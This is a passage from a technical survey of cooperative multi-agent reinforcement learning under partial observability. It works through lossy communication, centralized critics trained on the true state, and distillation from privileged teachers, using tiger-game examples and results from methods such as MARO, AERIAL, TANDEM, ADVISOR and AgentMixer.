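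This result depends on each player bearing his own losses, whereas a team in a Dec-POMDP shares them. Suppose that in the unusual situation joint boldness is worth 20 to the team, boldness by one agent alone is worth −100, and caution by both is worth 0. The agents agree in advance that the first will be bold whenever the situation arises, and the second whenever a notification reaches it. If 10% of notifications are lost, the plan is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = +8 in that situation. If 20% are lost, it is worth −4, and the team should stay cautious. But if the first agent then sends two copies, and each is lost independently, both fail only 4% of the time and the plan is worth +15.2. The team does well without ever having common knowledge. The impossibility matters to a designer who can't accept even one uncoordinated action, or whose agents have separate interests.

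### The tiger game over an unreliable channel

The tiger game is more forgiving than the generals' war, because an agent that opens the safe door alone still earns the team 9. Suppose that after the first step each agent reports its sound at no charge, that each report arrives with probability 0.9 independently of the other, and that an agent opens a door only if it receives a report matching its own sound. If both have heard correctly, both open the safe door with probability 0.81, just one does with probability 0.18, and both listen with probability 0.01. That averages 16.2 + 1.62 − 0.02 = 17.8. If both have misheard, the average is −40.5 − 18.18 − 0.02 = −58.7. If they heard different sounds, neither opens and they lose 2. The last step is therefore worth

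0.7225 × 17.8 − 0.0225 × 58.7 − 0.255 × 2 = +11.03.

Losing a tenth of the reports costs less than 2 points out of almost 15. For any delivery probability p, the value is 3.375p² + 11.44p − 2, so even a very poor channel is better than none. Much depends on what the agents do when they receive nothing. They could adopt the opposite rule and open unless a report contradicts them:

| Reports that arrive | Open only on a matching report | Open unless contradicted |
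|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | −12.2 |
| Half | +4.6 | +1.0 |
| 90% | +11.0 | +10.5 |
| All | +12.8 | +12.8 |

Corrupted messages do more harm than lost ones. If every report arrived but one in ten named the wrong side, the rule of opening only on a match would be worth +8.8, because agents with conflicting evidence would sometimes believe they agreed.

The better rule also depends on the penalty for acting alone. Suppose opening the safe door alone carried a penalty of 101, as opening the tiger's door alone does. At 90% delivery, waiting for a match would then be worth −3.3, which is worse than never opening a door. Opening unless contradicted would still be worth +8.0. The agents can treat silence as agreement because they usually hear the same thing. The generals can't treat it that way, because attacking without word from the other side would usually be a mistake.

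### Training agents for the channel they will have

The simplest remedy is to drop messages on purpose during training. *Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) replaces each teammate's entire message with zeros at a fixed rate but always leaves the agent its own observation. Kim and colleagues tested this with six or eight pursuers that had to surround two evaders on a grid, and a rate of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best. Dropout helped even when no messages were lost at execution. With eight agents, those that received every message in training did worse than those that received none, because the input had become too large to learn from. The dropout agents also did best when the researchers broke half the links at random after training, but agents trained without messages did better than them when all links were broken.

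Dropout also helped in the pursuit task that *Communication-Constrained Priors* used. Agents trained with a dropout rate of 0.2 averaged 70.3 on a perfect channel and 68.7 under the heaviest loss, where agents trained without dropout scored 1.5. The paper also changes the reward so that agents gain when intact messages influence their actions and lose when damaged ones do. This raised the score under the heaviest loss to 138.0, again with a very large spread. Training on the same kind of loss as in the test improved results in two other tasks, but it requires developers to know the channel in advance.

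*Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) aims for one set of policies that works on any channel. It adds a table C to the Dec-POMDP, whose entry pᵢⱼ is the probability that agent i receives agent j's observation at a given step. If every entry between different agents is 0, each agent receives only its own observations, and if every entry is 1, each agent receives everyone's. The agents have no access to C, and their score is the average reward over the tables they might face. In the paper's method, MARO, each agent uses a recurrent network to predict how everyone's observations will change, and replaces missing observations with the predictions.

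Santos and colleagues tested MARO with four learning algorithms on six tasks, with message delivery rates from 0 to 1. MARO matched or beat every method it was compared with in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and task. In one task, two pairs of agents must reach landmarks, but half of the agents see only horizontal positions and the others see only vertical ones. With QMIX, agents limited to their own observations scored −1,133 on this task, agents trained with message dropout scored −1,025, and MARO scored −850. On a foraging task, MARO scored 0.44, below the roughly 0.59 for message dropout, but dropping messages during MARO's training as well raised its score to 0.60. All the tests assumed that every observation gets through at the first step, so each prediction started from complete information.

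Prediction works here because a teammate's position can be predicted from where it was a moment ago. In the tiger game, what one agent hears isn't determined by anything its partner knows. An agent that replaced a missing report with the likeliest one would always assume that its partner had heard the same thing it did. It would then open a door unless a message contradicted it, which is the policy in the worse column of the table above. For such tasks, an agent needs to know that a message is missing and how uncertain its guess is.

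To deal with delay, Gao and colleagues have the sender forecast its own observations for the next few steps and include them in the message, so that part of it is still current on arrival. The receiver asks a teammate for a message only if the expected benefit over having no message exceeds a penalty for staleness. Forecasting five steps ahead, the longest possible delay, worked best. Beyond that, forecast errors outweighed the benefit. In the StarCraft scenario with the scout, this method won 73% of games under severe delays, compared with 45% for TGCNet, but it assumes that every message eventually arrives. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, test compressed messages on channels that lose some of them and report that performance stays high even under heavy compression.

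### Coordinating without messages

Agents can sometimes do without a channel. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes "tacit communication", in which agents first learn to cooperate using explicit messages that disappear by the end of training. They then rely on implicit signals and perform about as well as before. This works only if one agent's actions affect what another experiences, and in the tiger game an agent can't observe anything its partner does.

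Another approach uses what all agents can see. Suppose the two warehouse robots can see each other and the same pallet, and each knows the range of the other's camera. Each can work out that the other sees the pallet, that the other knows they both see it, and so on. The pallet's position is then common knowledge, though neither robot has sent a message. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (MACKRL; Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) builds a method on this idea. A controller for the whole group uses only the common knowledge of its members. It can choose a joint action or pass the decision down to smaller groups, which usually have more common knowledge, and at the lowest level to single agents acting on their local histories. Every agent runs its own copy of the controllers on the same input, so all the copies make the same decision. The method did well on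 a matrix game and on combat tasks in StarCraft II.

Coordination between two robots running the same controller depends on reliable sensors. If each robot's camera misses the pallet 5% of the time, independently of the other's, then only one robot sees it in 9.5% of cases. The two copies of the controller then work from different inputs and may choose incompatible actions. Neither robot can rule out this mismatch by looking again, for the same reason that the generals can't rule one out by sending another messenger.

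MACKRL's agents also share a random seed, a starting number from which each can generate the same sequence of apparently random numbers. Without a shared seed, copies of a controller that picks actions at random would pick different ones. After a dropped phone call, two people who each toss their own coin to decide whether to ring back get through half the time. If they share a coin, with heads meaning one rings and tails meaning the other does, they always get through. But a rule that the original caller rings back works just as well. In general, shared randomness can't raise the best value in a Dec-POMDP, because a random mixture of joint policies never averages more than the best policy in the mixture. Agents also can't use it to learn what their partners have seen. Tiger agents that used a shared coin to pick a door without listening would average −15, the same as if they always opened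 the right-hand door.

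## Second explanation: training relies on a state the agents will not see

The second explanation is about the information used to train the agents, whereas messages and shared views change what the agents know when they act. In a simulator, the learning algorithm can read the true state, and most CTDE methods use it to judge the agents' actions. The agents later have to act on their local histories. According to this explanation, the difference between the state and those histories, called the information gap, leads agents to learn behaviour that would suit someone who could see the state.

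### What a door is worth to someone who knows where the tiger is

Phan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the last step of the two-step tiger game. The tiger is behind the right-hand door. Both agents have listened once, and one heard it on the left and the other on the right. Their joint actions then have these values:

| Joint action | Value given the state | Value given both histories |
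|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open the left door | +20 | −15 |
| Both open the right door | −50 | −15 |
| One opens the left door, the other listens | +9 | −46 |
| One opens the right door, the other listens | −101 | −46 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |

As before, opposite sounds make the tiger equally likely to be behind either door, so listening is the best choice. But when the state is known, opening the left door looks best by a wide margin.

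A method makes this mistake if it picks the best action for each state and only then averages over the states:

Σₛ P(s | h) maxₐ R(s, a) = +20, but maxₐ Σₛ P(s | h) R(s, a) = −2.

The +20 comes from a plan that opens whichever door the tiger is not behind. Agents that cannot see the tiger cannot carry out this plan, even if they try to copy it from a teacher that sees the tiger, as the next section describes.

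State-based values also make listening look pointless. If the tiger's position is known, opening the safe door at once earns 20, and listening first reduces that to 18. Agents with local histories do better to listen, because opening an agreed door at once averages −15, while listening twice totals −4.

### When a central critic is biased

Critics in methods such as COMA and MADDPG avoid this mistake because they estimate the value of the agents' current policies, not of the best action in each state. The update for a given history then averages these estimates over the states in which that history occurs. In the example above, the estimate for opening the left door would be +20 half the time and −50 the other half, which averages to the correct −15. But a critic that uses only the state still misestimates the value of actions that depend on what the agents will do next.

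Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2023), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show where the error comes from. The value of joint action a after joint history h is

Q(h, a) = Σₛ P(s | h) Q(h, s, a).

A critic that receives only the state has to give one value to all the histories that can accompany that state. On average, its estimate for history h is

Σₛ P(s | h) Σₕ′ P(h′ | s) Q(h′, s, a),

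where P(h′ | s) is the share of visits to state s in which the agents' history was h′, with later visits counting for less. The second sum mixes in histories that the agents have not had. After those histories they would know more or less than they do now, and would act differently.

Lyu and colleagues demonstrate this with two tiger agents that listen twice and then each open the door their own evidence favours, or a random door if their two sounds disagree. Listening twice is worth −4 and opening the doors is worth −12.175 on average, so the whole plan is worth −16.175. The state stays the same throughout the game, so a critic that uses only the state cannot distinguish the first step from the third. Because the agents listen on two of every three steps and open doors on the other, the critic values listening as if they had a one-in-three chance of opening doors at each later step. That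 implies an average of three rounds of listening instead of two, for a value of −18.175.

The critic assigns the same −18.2 to listening whatever the agents have heard. The correct values, including one added here for opposite sounds, are far apart:

| What the agents have heard | Correct value of listening next | Critic's value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −16.2 | −18.2 |
| One sound each, from opposite sides | −52.7 | −18.2 |
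| Two sounds each, all from the left | +17.9 | −18.2 |

Lyu and colleagues give 19.93 for the last case because they leave out the 2-point penalty for listening. The first two cases also show the idea behind their general proof. After either history, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so any average over states gives both histories the same value, although the agents' prospects are very different. Telling the critic the time step would correct the first value but not the last. The critic would then value a third round of listening at about +4.0 in every case, since it would still average over everything the agents might have heard.

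Even an error of 2 points can reverse a ranking. A plan in which the agents listen once and then each act on the sound they heard is worth −14.2, slightly better than the −15 for opening an agreed door immediately. A state-only critic would assign listening a value of −16.2 and rank it second. Such a small error matters only where two options are nearly tied, but Lyu and colleagues prove that the bias in the gradient has no upper limit in general. They advise against state-only critics wherever agents must actively gather information.

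### When only the variance grows

In other cases the gradient is correct on average but varies more from sample to sample. Lyu and colleagues describe a barista who doesn't know whether a customer wants coffee or tea, and earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. Given only what the barista knows, serving tea is worth 0. A state-based critic returns +1 for some customers and −1 for others. These values average to 0, but the learner needs more samples to find that average. The values of +20 and −50 for opening the left door have the same effect on a larger scale, because each is 35 points from the correct −15.

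When a critic that uses only the state is unbiased, its gradient has at least as much variance as the gradient from a critic that uses the joint history. So the state-only critic is never better in both bias and variance, as long as both critics have learned their values accurately.

A critic with everyone's histories has a similar drawback compared with one that has only a single agent's history. The two are linked by

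Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ].

Agent i can respond only to its own history, so any information the central critic has about i's teammates averages out in the update. The central critic gives the same expected gradient as a critic that sees only agent i's history, but with more variance. In an example from the paper, two agents each see a random bit and have to guess the other's. The team gets 10 if both guess correctly, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. A critic with only one agent's history gives every guess a value of 0. A central critic gives 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, a variance of 50, and neither agent can use the extra information.

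This contradicts a common argument for CTDE, that a central critic helps agents coordinate. A joint-history critic may be easier to learn, but an accurate one doesn't lead to better joint behaviour than separate critics would.

### Giving the critic both the histories and the state

The remedy that Lyu and colleagues recommend is to keep the state but add the histories. Averaging Q(h, s, a) over the states that are possible after h gives exactly Q(h, a), so the bias disappears. When both tiger agents have heard the left side twice, for example, such a critic values another round of listening at +18 if the tiger is on the left and −52 if it is on the right. The probability of the left is 99.9%, so the average is the correct +17.9. The remaining disadvantage is variance:

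| Input to the critic | Gradient correct on average | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's history | Yes | Lowest of the unbiased critics |
| All histories | Yes | The same or higher |
| All histories and the state | Yes | The same or higher again |
| The state alone | Not in general | No lower than with all histories, if unbiased |

All these results assume accurate critics. In practice, a network has to learn the values from samples while the policies keep changing, and a short description of the state is often much easier to learn from than a long history. A critic that is wrong in theory may therefore end up with the smaller error.

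The experiments reflect this trade-off. On a pursuit task, the critic with both inputs clearly outperformed those with only one, especially late in training. The state-only critic did best on most of the StarCraft scenarios tested with COMA, and on a task where two agents push a box to a near target for 10 points or a far one for 100. In the box task, agents trained with history-based critics settled for the near target, while those trained with the state-only critic reached the far one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the bias may have helped these agents escape a poor solution.

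They attribute the StarCraft results to how little relevant information the game hides. Each unit sees everything within its range, and more distant units rarely affect what it should do next. Its latest observation is therefore nearly enough to choose an action, and different histories that lead to the same state have nearly the same value. The same holds for two robots that have to meet on a grid without seeing each other, since both can go to the centre and wait. The tiger game is different because a single sound is weak evidence and the agents need to remember several.

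### The state in factored values

The analysis of critics does not directly apply to methods that combine the agents' individual values into a team value, such as VDN and QMIX. In QMIX, the true state affects only the mixing network's weights. These weights cannot be negative, so the state never changes which action an agent ranks highest.

Phan and colleagues nevertheless treat QMIX as a method that approximates the values of agents who see the state, but Lyu and colleagues class it with methods that use both history and state. QMIX's structure fits Lyu and colleagues' description better, because it estimates the value of the next step using the actions that the agents would choose from their own histories, not the best action for the state. The state can still distort learning, because the weights that determine how much of each error reaches an agent's part differ from state to state.

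*On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theory behind such methods uses histories while the software uses the state, so the original justification doesn't cover the algorithms people run. To close this gap, the paper formally analyses the use of the state. It also proposes DuelMIX, which learns distinct value estimators for each agent and can represent a wider range of team values. The paper reports benefits on StarCraft II and box-pushing tasks.

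### AERIAL: replacing the state with the agents' memories

Phan and colleagues remove the true state from training. Their method, AERIAL (attention-based embeddings of recurrence in multi-agent learning), modifies QMIX by replacing the mixing network's state input with the hidden states of all the agents' recurrent networks, which carry the information stored in the agents' memory, including any errors.

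The agents' memories are related because the same tiger produced both sounds. Each agent hears the left side with probability 0.5, so if the sounds were independent, the first agent would hear left and the second right in 25% of games, but this happens in only 12.75%. To capture such relations, AERIAL passes the memories, which are the networks' hidden states, through an attention layer that learns how much weight to give each one based on the others. Errors in the mixing network do not flow back into the memories through this layer, so the agents' networks learn only from their own part of the team value. At execution, agents use only their own networks, as in QMIX.

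In a four-step tiger game, where the best possible value is 4.8, AERIAL averaged about 0 over 50 training runs. Without the attention layer it averaged about −8, which is the score for listening at all four steps. QMIX, three related methods and MAPPO all averaged about −15 because their agents opened the same door at once without listening.

That looks like the over-optimism expected from state-based values, but the same failure can occur without the state. In Lyu and colleagues' tiger experiment, agents trained with a critic that received only the joint history also learned to open an agreed door on the first step, while agents with separate critics did better. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the updates. While a partner's policy keeps changing, they argue, opening the correct door together is too unlikely to be worth attempting. Phan and colleagues also tested a version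 of AERIAL that received the raw joint history along with the state, and it did no better than −15. That combination should have removed the bias if the argument about critics is right. The tiger results therefore show that AERIAL learns the task better than the other methods, but not that the true state caused their failure.

The larger tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. AERIAL was competitive on the original version. After two million training steps, the win rates were:

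| Team against enemy | AERIAL | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against the same | 95% | 95% | 69% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 97% | 90% | 77% |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 52% | 59% | 90% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 96% | 81% | 74% |
| 5 marines against 6 | 77% | 67% | 61% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 18% | 2% | 21% |

Phan and colleagues do not claim a significant advantage here, since they regard most of these battles as largely solved. They argue that the original SMAC has exact observations and almost identical starting positions, so they built a harder version, MessySMAC. It reverses the sign of the measured values in an agent's observation with probability φ. It also makes the units take K random steps before the episode officially begins, during which the enemy can already attack. The main tests used φ = 15% and K = 10.

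AERIAL learned best on all six MessySMAC maps, and the version without attention came second on five. On the hardest map, only these two methods made notable progress. MAPPO made notable progress only in the battle against the zerglings. When Phan and colleagues varied φ and K, every method won less often as either increased, but AERIAL always had the highest average win rate. Its lead was clearest at or above the default levels of randomness.

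The version with the raw joint history and the state came last on every map, behind methods that used the state without the joint history. Phan and colleagues argue that a raw joint history is unsuitable because it assumes a central controller that can see everyone's observations. But the agents' hidden states are computed from the same histories, and Lyu and colleagues prove that a critic with the joint history gives a correct gradient for separate agents. A simpler explanation is that hidden states are easier to learn from because they are a short summary that the agents' networks have already learned to produce. If so, having a usable summary of the histories matters more than removing the state.

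### TANDEM: one critic with and without the hidden information

*TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) keeps the state but limits when it influences the agents. The method trains one critic and evaluates it twice at every step, once with the full state and once after hiding everything agent i cannot observe. Each evaluation gives an advantage, which estimates how much better or worse an action turned out than the critic expected. The first is the global advantage, Aᴳ, and the second is the local advantage, Aᵂ.

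If the two have the same sign, the agent's own view already shows whether the action was good, and TANDEM trains the policy on the local advantage alone. If the signs differ, a gate χ lets in some of the global advantage:

χ = tanh( max(−Aᴳ Aᵂ, 0) / (MAD + ε₀) ),

A = χ Aᴳ + (1 − χ) Aᵂ.

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures the typical spread of the products AᴳAᵂ in the current batch, and ε₀ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the spread is 2 and an action looks good locally (Aᵂ = +1) but bad given the state (Aᴳ = −2). The gate is then tanh(1) = 0.76, and the policy learns from 0.76 × (−2) + 0.24 × 1 = −1.28. If Aᴳ were +3 instead, the gate would be 0 and the policy would learn from +1. Both readings are trained to predict the same target, the return estimated from the full state, so they come to agree wherever the local view is sufficient.

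The local reading and the policies in the experiments both use the agent's current view and not its history. TANDEM therefore addresses what an agent cannot see now, but not what it needs to remember. In the tiger game, it would treat two agents alike if they had the same latest sound, even if one had heard three earlier sounds from the other side.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested it on three kinds of task. In the discovery task, agents search for targets with short-range sensors. In the sampling task, they collect values from an unknown field using noisy observations. In the wildfire task, firefighters leave to refill their tanks while fires start, spread and go out. Each has two versions with an information gap and a control version without one. The table gives the average reward at execution for TANDEM, for the best of six established methods, and for TANDEM with its gate fixed shut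 or fully open:

| Task | TANDEM | Best rival | Gate shut | Gate open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, small | 3.70 | 2.63 (MAPPO) | 3.81 | 4.12 |
| Discovery, larger | 6.91 | 5.48 (MAPPO) | 7.14 | 9.10 |
| Discovery, control | 6.29 | 5.99 (MAPPO) | 6.72 | 6.67 |
| Sampling, noise 0.1 | 38.87 | 37.42 (MAPPO) | 40.32 | 40.21 |
| Sampling, noise 0.2 | 37.79 | 31.68 (MAPPO) | 36.71 | 36.92 |
| Sampling, control | 41.16 | 39.19 (MAPPO) | 41.16 | 41.16 |
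| Wildfire, open | 290.1 | 284.5 (COMA) | 272.6 | 288.0 |
| Wildfire, more open | 306.6 | 315.3 (MAPPO) | 309.8 | 298.0 |
| Wildfire, control | 48.00 | 42.40 (MAPPO) | 48.00 | 48.00 |

TANDEM had the highest average of the seven methods on eight of the nine tasks, and on five of them it beat all six rivals by a statistically significant margin. But each result comes from a single training run, with random seed 42. The significance tests compare 100 test episodes, so they show that one trained team did better than another on those episodes, but not whether the difference would appear again if the methods were retrained. Reinforcement learning results often vary considerably between training runs.

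On the sampling and wildfire controls, the two readings are identical and the gate never opens, yet TANDEM still significantly outperforms every rival, so closing an information gap cannot explain its gains there. Much of TANDEM's lead may come from its critic's different architecture, which processes each agent and task separately and gives each agent its own value. Saleh Abadi and colleagues leave a comparison with a matched architecture to future work.

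Fixing the gate shut significantly reduced the reward on only one task, the open wildfire, where it fell from 290.1 to 272.6. On the larger discovery map, fixing the gate open significantly raised the reward from 6.91 to 9.10. With the gate open, the policy trains entirely on the global advantage, which is the source of the problem according to the second explanation. Yet this version did best on a task where agents see much less than the critic. The results support TANDEM as a training method more than they support its account of why other methods fail.

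### MAPPO's record

MAPPO's results are the main evidence against the second explanation. Its critic commonly uses the state, yet MAPPO was the strongest competing method on eight of the nine tasks in the TANDEM experiments and had the highest win rate on two of Phan and colleagues' six original SMAC maps. If training on the state generally ruined coordination, MAPPO should do much worse.

The input to MAPPO's critic varies, however. Saleh Abadi and colleagues describe the critic as using only the state. In Phan and colleagues' tests, each agent's critic received the state and that agent's current observation. Lyu and colleagues class MAPPO with the methods that use both history and state. According to Amato, the paper that introduced MAPPO also found that performance could be highest when designers hand-picked the features the critic needed. MAPPO's success is therefore partly evidence for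 choosing the critic's inputs well, not just for giving it the state.

Independent PPO is a useful comparison because it applies the same policy updates but gives each agent a critic based only on its own information. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it performed strongly, and others in which a central critic made agents perform worse. These results fit their proof that central and separate history-based critics give the same gradient on average. They also suggest that the state added little on those tasks. If so, we can't learn much from those tasks about the harm it does.

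A state-only critic is provably biased, but the size of the bias depends on the task. It is large in the tiger game, where agents have to collect evidence and remember it, and small in the original SMAC, where a unit's current view is nearly enough to act on. MAPPO's poor results on MessySMAC are consistent with this pattern. But the version of AERIAL that combined the joint history with the state did even worse there, so the bias is probably not the only reason these methods do poorly when observations are noisy.

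## Copying a teacher that sees everything

The critics in the previous section use the true state to judge the agents' actions, but developers can also use it to choose those actions. A single controller, the teacher, first learns to run the whole team from the full state, which is far easier than solving a Dec-POMDP. Each agent, now a student, then learns to reproduce its own part of the teacher's behaviour from its local history. Researchers call this second step distillation.

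The students can fail badly even if they copy a perfect teacher as accurately as their information allows. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls this asymmetric learning failure.

### What a perfect copy looks like

The training software compares the student's action probabilities with the teacher's in many situations and minimises the average difference,

E[ KL( π_T(a | s) ‖ π(a | h) ) ].

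Here π_T is the teacher's policy, which depends on the state s, and π is the student's, which depends on the history h. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. For one history, the part that the student can influence is

−Σₛ P(s | h) Σₐ π_T(a | s) log π(a | h).

The term log π(a | h) is the same for every state, so the teacher's probabilities can be added up over the states first. That leaves −Σₐ π̄(a | h) log π(a | h), with

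π̄(a | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) π_T(a | s),

and this is smallest when π equals π̄. The best student plays each action with the teacher's probability for it, averaged over the states that the student cannot tell apart.

A team's joint policy is the product of its agents' separate policies, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each agent, and each student minimises its own term. Agent i therefore learns the teacher's average policy given hᵢ alone, and the students lose both the state information and the correlation between their actions. Li and colleagues prove a version of this result, but they average the joint policy as a whole, and that average is not generally a product of separate policies.

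In the tiger game, a teacher that sees the tiger always opens the safe door with both agents. Before they have heard anything, its students each open either door with probability one half, independently of each other. They open different doors half the time, which the teacher never does, and their average reward is 0.25 × 20 − 0.25 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −57.5. They would average −15 if they agreed on a door and both opened it. The teacher never listens because it already sees the tiger, so students that copy its average behavior never listen either.

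With continuous actions, even a single student can do something the teacher never would. Suppose a teacher steers 20 degrees left or right around a pit in the ice, depending on which side is safe, and each direction is equally common. A student that cannot see the pit and has to output a bell curve of steering angles will centre the curve on zero, so its most likely action is to drive straight into the pit.

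### Two agents and two passages

Li and colleagues illustrate the failure with two agents that must cross to opposite sides through one of two passages. Their sizes change from episode to episode, and neither can see the other's size. Each passage fits two small agents or one big one, and passage 1 is shorter. The paper gives no probabilities, so the following numbers are only an example.

Let each agent be big with probability one half, independently. The teacher sends both through passage 1 if both are small, and otherwise sends A through passage 1 and B through passage 2. Student A can copy this perfectly, since it always takes passage 1. Student B can copy it when B is big. When B is small, the teacher's choice depends on A's size, so B takes each passage half the time:

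| A | B | Teacher's choice for B | Student B takes passage 1 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Passage 1 | Half the time | None |
| Big | Small | Passage 2 | Half the time | Half the time |
| Small | Big | Passage 2 | Never | None |
| Big | Big | Passage 2 | Never | None |

Each row is equally likely, so the students collide in one episode in eight. If B always took passage 2, they would never collide.

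Student B makes the detour through passage 2 in three quarters of the episodes, as often as the teacher does, but sometimes in the wrong episodes. If a detour carries a penalty of d and a collision a penalty of C, the students' average penalty is 3d/4 + C/8, while always splitting gives a penalty of d. Always splitting is therefore better when C > 2d. When C < 2d, a small B should always take passage 1. Choosing at random never does better than the better of these two rules.

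### The same failure with a single agent

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) trained a robot policy on camera images to copy an expert that saw the full state. The paper reports that the copy learned faster at first than a policy trained on reward with a state-based critic, but levelled off at a lower performance. It suggests that the expert may have relied on information missing from the images.

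*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) proves the averaging result and introduces tasks that expose it. In one task, an agent chooses among several doors. The first opens only with a long fixed code and gives a reward of 1. The others are unlocked. One of them gives 2 and the rest give −2, and their order changes every episode. A teacher that knows the order goes straight to the best door and never enters the code. Its student therefore never learns the code and picks among the unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3 when there are four doors in total.

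In *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020) measured the loss on two small grids. On Frozen Lake, only the teacher can see a patch of weak ice. On Tiger Door, the student can detour to press a button that reveals the hazard, but the teacher already knows where the hazard is and never presses the button.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Best possible with the student's view |
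|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

Warrington and colleagues used a version of DAgger, a method in which the student acts and the teacher labels every situation the student reaches. Better coverage of the student's mistakes would not have helped, because the labels were correct for an agent that could see the hazard, and the student could not.

In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call such teachers "impossibly good" because no learner without their information can match them. They give criteria for when a learner can still recover the best policy given what it can see. For other cases, they offer a method that also uses the task's reward, and they report that it beat strong alternatives in grid worlds and a first-person video game.

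### Ignoring the teacher or changing it

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, has the student copy the teacher only where copying is possible. An auxiliary policy tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's view. In each state, imitation gets the weight

w = exp(−α × KL(teacher ‖ auxiliary policy)),

where α is a constant the developer sets, and learning from reward gets the remaining 1 − w. If the teacher always picks one action in a given state, w is simply pᵅ, where p is the probability that the auxiliary policy gives that action. In the passage example with α = 4, a big B would learn by pure imitation. A small B would give imitation a weight of only 1/16 and learn mostly from reward.

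On the door task, ADVISOR reached the best possible score of 1, while imitation alone scored −0.59 and reward learning alone scored 0. Weihs and colleagues also tested it on a navigation task for several cooperating agents with a limited range of vision. ADVISOR scored −405.6, imitation −416.7 and reward learning −456.0. Imitation did better than reward learning on this task, so copying a teacher does not always fail badly.

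A predictable teacher can still be a bad one to copy. Warrington and colleagues simulated a car passing a parked truck, with a child running out from behind it in half the trials. The teacher knows whether the child is there and brakes only if it is. If the child were there in one trial in ten and α were 4, imitation would get a weight of 0.9⁴, or 66%, in trials where the teacher speeds past, and 0.01% in trials where it brakes. Imitation would still strongly train the student to speed, and the student's reward would have to outweigh that training. Weihs and colleagues mention other weights that compare all the states the student cannot distinguish, which would reduce this problem.

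Warrington and colleagues change the teacher instead. Their method, A2D, alternately trains the student to copy the teacher and adjusts the teacher to raise the student's reward. In the driving example, the teacher learns to slow down near the truck even when the road is clear. A2D found the best policy for the student's view on both grids and avoided collisions in the driving test.

*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) objects that ADVISOR's auxiliary policy and A2D's teacher both take time before they can give useful guidance. A2D also needs a teacher that the software can modify, which rules out a human expert. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues hide some of the task's information from the human demonstrator, who then has to explore as the student will. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), which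 trains language-model agents, lets the teacher use privileged information only as long as its actions stay close to those of a teacher without it. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), the extra information only determines how much weight each recorded action gets when the policy learns to reproduce it.

### AgentMixer's consistency constraint

AgentMixer applies the idea of an adjustable teacher to teams. It trains the teacher and the students together, and builds the teacher out of the students' policies. A network called the policy modifier takes in all the local policies and the true state, and produces a joint policy for use in training. A constraint called Individual-Global-Consistency (IGC) then limits what the state can change:

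Mo(π_joint) = (Mo(π₁), …, Mo(πₙ)),

where Mo is the most probable action. It resembles IGM, but it compares action probabilities where IGM compares values.

With continuous actions, the centre of each agent's bell curve comes from its own history and the modifier sets only the width, so the state can influence how widely the agents explore but not which action they favour. In the passage example, a small B must favour the same passage whatever A's size. The joint policy therefore cannot learn the original teacher's rule, and which passage B should favour depends on the reward. The constraint is looser with discrete actions, where the modifier adds an offset to the logarithm of each action's probability. The formula allows a large offset to change which action is most likely.

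Li and colleagues prove that the resulting local policies form an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent receives a recommended action, the recommendations may depend on one another, and no agent can gain more than ε by replacing its recommendations with other actions. The proof assumes that each update improves the joint policy, as in an idealised version of the algorithm. It also assumes that IGC makes the joint policy equal to the local ones, but IGC only makes their most probable actions match.

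Even if these assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak, because the proof defines ε as the gap between the policy it reaches and the best joint policy, and nothing limits that gap. Since all agents share one reward, any policy satisfies the guarantee. For example, a tiger team that always opened different doors would satisfy it with ε = 120. Even an exact equilibrium, with ε = 0, can perform poorly, as with the tiger agents that always open the right-hand door.

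The experiments are better evidence for the method. In Ant-v2, a simulated four-legged robot, each leg is an agent that senses only itself. Li and colleagues trained a full-state teacher and used plain distillation to produce a policy from it. That policy did very well in training but poorly in the test, while AgentMixer did well in both. This comparison isolates the failure more clearly than any other in the paper.

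They also tested AgentMixer on SMACv2, a more random version of the StarCraft benchmark. The table gives median win rates beside those of the best rival that acts on local observations and the best that still receives everyone's observations at execution:

| Battle | AgentMixer | Best local rival | Best rival with all observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 68% | 51% | 55% |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 71% | 48% | 63% |
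| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 66% | 48% | 51% |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 47% | 40% | 52% |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 50% | 29% | 46% |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 52% | 46% | 52% |

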